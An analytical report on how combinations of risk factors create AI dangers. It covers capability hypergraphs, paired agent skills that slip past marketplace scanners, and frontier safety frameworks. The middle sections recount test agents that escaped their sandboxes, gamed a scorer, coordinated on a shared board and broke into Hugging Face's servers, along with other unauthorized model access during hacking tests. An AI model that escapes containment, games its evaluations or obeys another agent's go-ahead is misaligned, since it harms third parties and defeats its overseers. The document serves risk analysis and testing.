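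Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph in which an arrow from u to v means that u is enough to produce v. Such a graph can't represent the example correctly. Arrows from u₁ and u₂ to f would mark each agent as dangerous by itself, but without them the graph would mark the pair as safe. In any graph of this kind, two agents together can reach only what at least one of them could reach alone. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, where one arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present. An engineer could also add a point for "u₁ and u₂ together" to the ordinary graph, as Spera concedes, but only after noticing that the combination matters.

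Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have known the underlying fact for decades. His more practical contribution is a check that pools the capabilities of a group of agents, applies every rule until nothing new appears, and looks for forbidden results. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. A group is dangerous exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal dangerous set, which engineers call a minimal cut set.

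Two of the paper's other theorems appear to be wrong. The first is that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns. In the three-capability example, u₁ or u₂ alone gives a total of one capability, but both together give three, so the returns increase. The second is that there is probably no fast way to check whether a given set is a minimal dangerous set. But we can check this by running Spera's own procedure on the whole set and then again with each member left out, which takes only 11 runs for a set of ten.

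Listing all the minimal dangerous sets is the hard part. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten steps, and each step can be done with either of two capabilities. The 20 capabilities then form 1,024 minimal dangerous sets.

The framework also assumes that adding a capability never makes a group safer. This assumption fails if one member of the group is a safeguard, such as a monitor that stops an agent's harmful actions. Removing the monitor could then make a safe group dangerous.

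Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools contained a step that needed two or more capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in one public collection and 36.5% in the other. Single-capability graphs therefore often leave out real requirements. Most of these requirements are presumably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure does not measure how many combinations are dangerous.

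In the first collection, an automatic rule identified the joint requirements, and people checked only a tenth of the sample. Tests on two more collections were still pending. Spera works for a company called Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the method, so he has a commercial interest in it.

### When nobody can list the capabilities

Spera's procedure works only if somebody has written down every capability and rule, and an agent that writes and runs its own programs doesn't come with a complete list. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026), Franco and Gershenson also concluded that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. Much of their paper explains why even a single agent can be impossible to check.

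An AI agent might run a harmless program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, we would have to predict whether the first program ever finishes. A classic result in computer science shows that no general method can do this for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but may take impractically long.

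The same reasoning shows how a list of approved tools can fail. If one approved tool runs code, the agent can give it a dangerous program as ordinary input, and the log will contain only approved tools. These results rule out a method that works for all possible agents, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, most likely one that can do very little.

### Skills that pass inspection one at a time

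Users can extend an agent by downloading skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. Online marketplaces scan skills for malicious content, generally one at a time. In *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested what these scans miss by collecting 4,000 public skills and looking for pairs that could together cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as stealing login details or destroying files. About 98% of the skills they selected passed each of three scanners.

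They then ran the pairs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, without altering the skills. The prompt described only an innocent task. Each row of the next table covers 560 pairs.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Pairs that did the harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| Both skills related in topic to the harm | 7.1% |
| Each skill supplying a different part of the harm | 17.0% |

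The study defines its target as harm that neither skill does alone, so by that definition each rate counts only harm that comes from combining the two skills. The middle row suggests that looking for skills on suspicious topics is not a very good way to find dangerous pairs. The harm requires two skills that do different jobs, and two skills that both handle passwords may do the same one.

The last row also shows a limit of the theory. The researchers chose these pairs because they appeared to have all the necessary capabilities, so Spera's procedure would presumably flag them all, yet 83% of them did no harm. The agent also has to connect the two skills, and whether it does depends on the model and the prompt. When the prompt contained information that helped to connect them, the average rate of harm was 27.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. But for one of the eight harms,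 the theft of a type of access key, GPT-4o-mini had the higher rate, at 42.9% compared with 25.7%. A marketplace that tested pairs with only one model could therefore approve some that are harmful with another.

Attackers can also adapt skills to each other. When Zhou and colleagues edited both skills in the chosen pairs, the rate under the innocent prompt rose from 17.0% to 52.3%. On average, 92% to 97% of the skills still passed each scanner.

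These rates show how large the testing problem is. The 4,000 skills form about eight million pairs, and if 3.1% of those pairs could do a given harm, there would be roughly 250,000 dangerous pairs to find. The rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, who doesn't install skills at random or search for harmful pairs.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited in his call for a slowdown grew out of an AI safety test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet access.

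According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found they could leave each other notes on a shared service for installing software. Unknown flaws in the same service also gave them access to the internet. They found login details online for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and used them and other unknown flaws to break into its systems. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

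Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

The research organisation METR investigated separately, with a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the main message board, including the 700 or so that later attacked Hugging Face. Many had been stuck on tasks that were probably impossible.

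Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents would have had little reason to attack if they had expected their cheating to succeed, so their belief in a safeguard against cheating seems to have made the break-in more likely, though that is a poor reason to let models cheat.

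### Which conditions were necessary?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The company's two accounts also mention other conditions. The incident resembles the accidents Perrow described, in which small failures combine. Agents can combine weaknesses into a route that, according to OpenAI, "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

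| Condition | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | 22% of all tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board |
| Very long working time | Agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often |
| A channel between agents | The group did things that METR thinks a lone agent probably could not |
| Training that had rewarded workarounds | Tampering with the environment became more common during training |
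| No production safeguards | With them, models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI's current monitors would have raised an alarm over a day before the breach |
| Unknown software flaws and exposed logins | The agents used them to get out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face |

A condition can contribute to an incident without being necessary for it. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task, which makes impossible tasks a very plausible cause. But 7% of the tasks discussed had been solved by some model, so an agent didn't need an unsolved task to get involved. We don't know whether the agents working on those solved tasks would have started a board themselves.

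The evidence on production safeguards comes closest to an experiment. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure with and without the software and instructions that surround its public products. OpenAI changed the software and instructions at the same time, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Its description of the test doesn't name the model, and METR reports that during its investigation the research model was unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers.

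The claim about monitoring is weaker. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it isn't surprising that they recognise the same behaviour. Monitoring also isn't enough on its own, because an attack can continue if staff respond wrongly to an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided not to stop the test.

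A simple calculation shows why the channel between agents could matter so much. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. The chances that the break-in succeeds are as follows.

| | Agents work alone | Agents share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 agents | 0.1% | 99.99% |

The danger here requires both a large number of agents and a way to share discoveries. Testing one agent at a time would reveal almost no danger, and neither would testing 1,000 truly isolated agents. How much a safeguard helps also depends on the number of agents. With sharing, a safeguard that reduced the number willing to take part from 1,000 to 10 would lower the chance from 99.99% to 0.09%, but one that reduced the number from 100,000 to 1,000 would hardly change the chance.

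The channel also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused and left, but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Meta's rule mainly covers untrusted input from outsiders. Here the agents supplied untrusted input to each other, inside a system its designers thought they had closed.

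Similar incidents at other organisations help separate the conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

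| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking | Reduced | Off | Off |
| Route to the internet | Agents forced it open | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |

This kind of harm therefore didn't require unknown flaws in the sandbox, because two of the three organisations had left internet access open. It doesn't seem to have required a large group of cooperating agents either. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its first three incidents involved only six runs in total, although none was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. All the cases involved a capable model, reduced safeguards and some route to real systems. These three conditions are a reasonable first guess at a minimal dangerous set for a smaller break-in, but a break-in on the scale of July's may also have needed the message board.

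Even this guess leaves out what the models believed. Anthropic reports that in its cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, wrote that they were attacking a real company. The instructions could matter too, but Forlini notes that OpenAI's report doesn't include the prompt it gave its agents.

### The runs in which nothing happened

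An incident proves that a combination can do harm. To estimate how often it does, we would also need to count the times when the same conditions were present and no harm resulted, but people rarely investigate those.

Anthropic came unusually close to counting such incidents. It first reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found four, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included far more ordinary work.

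All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so they should be compared with other runs that had the same open connection. Neither figure gives the risk when a capable model has both reduced safeguards and a route to the internet. Six harmful runs would put that risk at 10% if there were 60 runs with that connection, but at 0.01% if there were 60,000.

The evidence on the lethal trifecta has the same gap. It consists largely of demonstrations by researchers who were looking for flaws, and it leaves out agents that have all three elements but have never leaked anything. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. A low rate of theft would still be poor evidence of safety, because attackers choose their targets. An assistant could handle a million harmless emails and then leak its owner's files in response to the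 first email written to steal them.

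## What current risk assessments and safety frameworks do about combinations

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document in which an AI developer names the severe dangers it will test for and the precautions it will take if its models become capable of causing them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anyone with the power to delay a model who considers combinations of risk factors will probably do so under one of these frameworks.

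### One threshold for each danger

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or an estimate of the risk itself. They usually chose capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed on which capabilities to watch: helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously. Some frameworks added persuasion or deception.

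Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need |
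| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the AI, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has some capacity for independent action and subterfuge |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or it plausibly causes a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

The third threshold already covers a combination of risk factors, because a model meets it only if it is both capable of deception and trusted with access to something important.

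OpenAI handles access differently, by assuming that a model has the right tools and access so that it doesn't have to assess them separately. Under that assumption, a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The company was already revising its framework in August, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

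Anthropic's framework is a clear case of a developer accounting for an interaction between dangers. Its fourth threshold covers the automation of AI research, which the company warns could make the threats covered by the other three develop very quickly. Automation could also make those threats harder to assess, because AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about itself. Anthropic therefore recommends much stricter standards of evidence once AI research is automated.

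The definition of this threshold also shows how one factor can hide another. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress then looks normal. Under a clarification made in July, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the slowdown might continue to offset the speed-up. But if the shortage ended, progress would double without any change in the AI tools, so the threshold is safe to use only if somebody also monitors the chip supply.

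### Several low ratings and one overall judgement

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that must analyse each threat and then give an overall risk assessment. Anthropic's policy contains no rule for deriving the overall assessment from the separate analyses. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that other developers' AI poses risks anyway.

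Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered four threats. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic raised its rating for two of them, neither above "low". Misalignment had previously been rated "very low". Automated R&D stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because models had become too capable for the best tests to tell them apart.

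If the four threats were independent, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, the total chance would be just under 4%, and adding the four chances would be accurate enough. But faster AI research would make several of them more likely at once, and words such as "low" can't show by how much. An earlier Anthropic risk report did give "acceleration dynamics" a separate section, outside the chapters on individual threats.

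The reasoning about combinations is more explicit within a single threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its chapter on misalignment, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. A catastrophe by this route requires ability, misalignment and a failure of safeguards, so their probabilities multiply.

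Four kinds of evidence support the claim that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at even and each piece of evidence alone would divide them by three. The chance falls to 1.2% if the four pieces are independent, but only to 25% if they all rest on one shared assumption. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. That would weaken the evidence from both present and past tests.

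Nobody is specifically assigned to look for dangers that span chapters. Anthropic's own specialists draft the reports. Outside reviewers can divide the chapters by expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each chapter. Both reviews that METR published in 2026 covered the section on automated R&D. A biology expert and an AI research expert could each approve a chapter without either asking how faster research would change the biological threat.

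The full report does go to at least 200 employees, one of whom might notice, but the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why relying on this is risky. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some people among NASA's many teams and contractors knew a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation never brought that knowledge together, and the shuttle exploded.

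### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a reversal in the sense used earlier, because a pause lowers the risk if rivals are careful but may raise it if they aren't. The argument also favors a company that doesn't want to pause, but the race models give it some support.

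The new policy has a set of commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated R&D threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if needed |
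| Rivals are close, and at least one cannot | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row combines a very capable model, a close race and a careless rival. The race models predict the most pressure to cut corners in this case, and Anthropic promises the least here under its policy, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also promises a serious effort to adopt any better safeguard that a rival has introduced, if the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

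The outcome in the last row becomes more likely as the number of close rivals grows. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all of them are falls from 80% with one rival to 51% with three and 26% with six. Missing information has the same effect as a careless rival, because the first two commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors. A company's promise to delay is therefore worth more in an industry with few developers and good outside inspection. Someone who scored the policy without looking at the industry would misjudge it.

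### Looking for pairs and triples

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit method for finding combinations. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the events that lead to them. The AI version divides a system into four kinds of "aspects": its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as tools and access) and the parts of society it could harm.

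Assessors first take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level it could plausibly reach, and hold the others fixed. They can then examine pairs, with three questions about each:

- Does the pair open a route to harm that neither aspect opens alone?
- Does it amplify a risk that already exists?
- Does it change the nature of a risk?

All three questions are about extra danger. None covers whether one aspect makes another redundant or lowers the risk, so an assessor could follow the method faithfully and never record a reversal.

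There are too many combinations of three or more factors to go through them all, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on lists of threats that people already know about or can imagine. In their example, an AI with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could plan a sophisticated attack, but an AI with only two of the three could not.

The search for pairs would miss this attack because it requires reasoning, knowledge and access together. An AI with only reasoning and knowledge can't get in, one with only knowledge and access can't devise the plan, and one with only reasoning and access doesn't know the weaknesses. The first step, which examines one aspect at a time, catches the attack only if the system already has the other two. For example, if a system has the knowledge and access but reasons poorly, imagining better reasoning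 reveals the danger. If it has only the knowledge, improving either reasoning or access alone reveals nothing, and the assessment will include the attack only if somebody has put it on a list.

This attack is easy to think of, but an assessor who wrote a list in June 2026 might well have left out the message board that OpenAI's test agents used to organise themselves.

A company in a hurry can also skip the search for pairs, since only the more thorough versions of the assessment include it. Assessors who include it record each combination they find as a new scenario, with its own estimates and an explanation of how the aspects affect each other.

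### Why the largest risk is not the total

Each scenario gets a severity from 1 to 6 and a likelihood from 0 to 8, and a table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors estimate the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if they do. Using conditional probabilities accounts for dependence between the steps, provided that assessors estimate them well.

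The final report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached in each group of aspects, and the highest level overall, rather than adding the risks up. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let many minor scenarios dilute a serious one. The card lists single aspects and combinations in separate columns, so readers can see whether examining pairs changed the result.

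The maximum works well for some of the patterns in the invented tables at the start and badly for others. When either factor was enough on its own, the true risk with both was 42%. The larger single risk, 40%, is much closer to that than the 79% from adding the effects. When both factors were required, the maximum is correct (40%) if somebody entered the combination and far too low (1%) if nobody did. When the factors were separate routes to harm, the risks were 6% and 9% singly and 13% together, so the maximum is too low.

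The last problem gets worse as the number of scenarios grows. Suppose an assessment contains twenty independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a 3% chance of happening. The report card looks the same as it would with one such scenario, although the chance that at least one happens is 46%. If the scenarios are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 3%, if they always occur together, to 60%, if no two ever do. The maximum is therefore the lowest overall chance consistent with the estimates. A careful reader would notice the problem from a second output, which counts the scenarios at every level of severity and likelihood.

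The method remains largely untested. In 2025 it was an early version of a spreadsheet in its first user trials, and estimates of events that have never happened are hard to check. Wisakanto and colleagues also say that risk assessment badly needs ways to model failures that several AI systems share. But unlike a verbal rating, their method makes assessors write down which combinations they considered.

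### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Kroll and colleagues think much of this effort mistakenly starts with individual components. They come from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents as products of a whole organisation and its technology. In their view, tests of a model's accuracy, fairness or alignment assess only one component. Good results are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe, because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

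One of their examples is an algorithm that American health care providers used to decide which patients needed extra help. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. But Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. The harm required both the use of cost as a measure and the inequality in spending. The developers had worried about bias, but they didn't see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

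The Boeing 737 MAX 8 is another example. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing had credited the subsystem alone with a safety record that also depended on the tanker.

This is a strong objection to treating a model's test score as a measure of safety, but a weaker one to testing models at all. A developer whose model is used in thousands of products can't inspect each one, and whoever does inspect a product needs to know what the model inside it can do. Kroll and colleagues accept that component tests are necessary. They also reject the question of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which is the main concern of several of the frameworks they criticise, so their evidence comes from accidents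 in existing systems.

To improve thresholds, Raman and colleagues recommend that developers test how capabilities interact and how models interact with each other, and that thresholds include a margin of safety. They also warn about general models working with smaller, specialised AI tools. Their list of risks has eight categories, which form 28 pairs and 56 triples. A team could discuss every pair at this level of detail in a few days, so the number of combinations doesn't justify examining none of them.

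An alternative is to set the limit on risk itself. A 2024 draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI moved toward this approach by asking developers to state when they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. Such a limit covers every combination that raises the risk, but a developer can apply it only after estimating the risk from those combinations. Raman and colleagues concede that for new kinds of catastrophe the estimate may be a very broad range rather than a clear line.

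### The case for keeping thresholds separate

That difficulty is the best reason to keep separate thresholds. A company can test against a limit on one capability, a reviewer can check it, and a regulator can enforce it. If the limit is cautious enough, it should also leave a margin for some interaction with other risk factors.

Recently it has been less clear whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic revised its definition of automated R&D in April and July 2026, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold,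 based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Yet in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model probably hadn't met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the company's research as a whole and the documentation concerns a single model. But the commitments about rivals depend on whether Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable *model*, so it is unclear whether they now apply.

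A defender of separate thresholds could argue that if companies and reviewers can't agree on one factor, they will hardly do better with two. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous report, had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D alone. This is a fair objection to complicated formulas, but it doesn't make the separate thresholds any more accurate.

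Enforcement has also been weak where thresholds are voluntary. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the February rewrite broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. Both may be right. Anthropic gave up the old thresholds because it could not control what its rivals did. A law binding all developers would remove that reason, at least within one country.

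Setting a cautious threshold for each risk factor can prevent dangerous combinations, but it can also exclude many safe ones. Suppose an AI's hacking skill and its access to important systems are each scored from 0 to 1, and the danger is unacceptable when their product exceeds 0.25. Capping each score at 0.5 rules out every dangerous combination, but it also rules out safe ones such as a skill of 0.9 with access of 0.1. If all combinations were equally common, about 60% would be safe, but the caps would allow only 25% of all combinations.

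The caps work because whoever set them knew about the interaction. Suppose instead that a company decides how much skill to allow by testing models with today's access of 0.25. Even perfect skill then seems acceptable, so the company sets no limit on it. When the company later doubles the access, the danger can reach twice the acceptable level without anyone crossing a threshold.

OpenAI assumes that a model has the right tools and access, which avoids this mistake as long as the company can reproduce the worst case in a test. It can often do so for access, but the number of cooperating copies is harder because it has no obvious maximum. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical in July 2026, when its agents used unknown flaws to leave their sandbox and break into Hugging Face. That comes close to the definition of Critical, except that hundreds of agents did it by sharing what they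 found. METR judged that a lone agent probably couldn't have done what the group did. This suggests that the internal model that did most of the work would not have met the threshold alone, though no one assessed it in time to find out.

Caution works least well for reversals, because no direction is always the cautious one. If a pause by one company reduces the risk when rivals are careful but increases it when they are reckless, no fixed rule about that company's models is safe in both cases.

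A rule can cover a combination and still be clear. Meta's Rule of Two does this, despite its gaps. Anthropic's rule on outside review does too. It requires a review when a report covers a highly capable model and also omits information that an independent researcher would need. Neither condition alone triggers the review. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether either condition holds.

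## Methods for finding and measuring combinations

With 12 risk factors that are each absent or present, an assessor faces 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,096 full combinations. Running every full combination 100 times would take about 410,000 tests, and a thirteenth factor would double that. Software testers, statisticians, safety engineers and forecasters have found methods that need far fewer tests. The best method depends on whether the harm occurs every time or only sometimes, and on whether testing is possible.

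### Sixty-six pairs in seven tests

Switching on several factors in a single test checks many pairs at once. Combinatorial testing uses a short list of tests in which every pair of factors appears in all four settings: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. For 12 factors, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum as seven tests. Fifteen tests cover every setting of every triple, and 24 cover every setting of every group of four.

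One of their constructions produces the seven tests. Every factor is off in the first test. Across the other six, each factor is off in two tests and on in four, and no two factors are off in the same two tests.

| Test | Factors off | Factors on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | The other eight |
| 3 | E, F, G, H | The other eight |
| 4 | A, E, I, J | The other eight |
| 5 | B, F, K, L | The other eight |
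| 6 | C, G, I, K | The other eight |
| 7 | D, H, J, L | The other eight |

Suppose E and I cause harm whenever both are on, and nothing else does. Tests 2, 5 and 7 then fail. Only E, G and I are on in all three, and each of them is also on in a test that passed, so none of them does harm alone. Three more tests, each with a different two of them on and everything else off, would identify the harmful pair.

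With 12 factors, changing one at a time from a safe baseline takes 13 tests, but it never turns two factors on together, so it would miss every one of the 66 possible pairs that is harmful only in combination. Starting with all the factors on and removing one at a time reveals factors that are jointly required for the harm, because removing any of them stops it. It doesn't reveal two factors when either one is enough to cause the harm, because the harm continues when only one is removed.

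The seven tests work here because E and I together always cause harm. If they caused harm only 10% of the time, there would be a 73% chance that all three tests containing both would pass. Seven tests are also far too few to detect small changes in rates. Distinguishing a 2% rate of harm from a 4% rate, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 1,100 runs under each condition.

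### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing pairs of conditions makes sense only if most failures need no more than two. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began checking this in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* later collected the results for six kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with at most the stated number of conditions.

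| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

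Testing every pair would therefore have missed between 3% and 47% of these failures, and testing every triple between 1% and 26%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six settings as "effectively exhaustive", but also states that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

These figures are encouraging for searching AI risk factors by pairs and triples, but they may not carry over to AI. They include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough information to count the conditions, and the most complicated failures may be the hardest to explain. NIST also notes that as developers fix the simple failures, those that remain may need more conditions to trigger them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events,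 as they often do when an AI agent works on a long task.

### Combination tests on AI models

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) suggests that testing changes to an AI model's input one at a time can miss failures that appear when changes are combined. Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about pictures. They changed the picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the wording of the question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations. Two Qwen models gave a wrong answer under at least one combination for 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were.

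Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem. The failures were also concentrated in a minority of questions. If failures had been independent, with a 0.5% chance for every question on each of the 400 tests, about 87% of questions would have failed at least one test.

Lists of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. These lists treat the kind and strength of each change as separate settings, so a failure that needs a particular blur and a particular typing error depends on four settings, and covering every pair does not guarantee that all four are tested together. Starting with the 25 harshest combinations found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests by other models' failures found about 80%. Of the questions that passed all 25 of the harshest combinations, 11% to 14% failed a different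 one. A developer who tests only the supposed worst case can therefore miss failures in milder conditions.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's accuracy under larger combinations of changes instead of testing them. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after a change in contrast, 80% after a change in scale and 70% after blurring. If the changes act independently, it should be right 72% of the time after the first two and 50.4% after all three. The tester compares the prediction for each pair with real results. If they match, the tester can multiply the separate rates to predict accuracy under all three changes. If they don't, the tester uses a statistical model trained on the single and paired results. In five image and language tasks, the method estimated average accuracy under three and four changes with an error below 7% and reduced computation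 by 60% to 80%.

Multiplying the separate results is a good way to estimate average performance, but it could fail completely on the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. No single element or pair produces a theft, so this method predicts no theft when all three are present.

### How many runs an interaction takes

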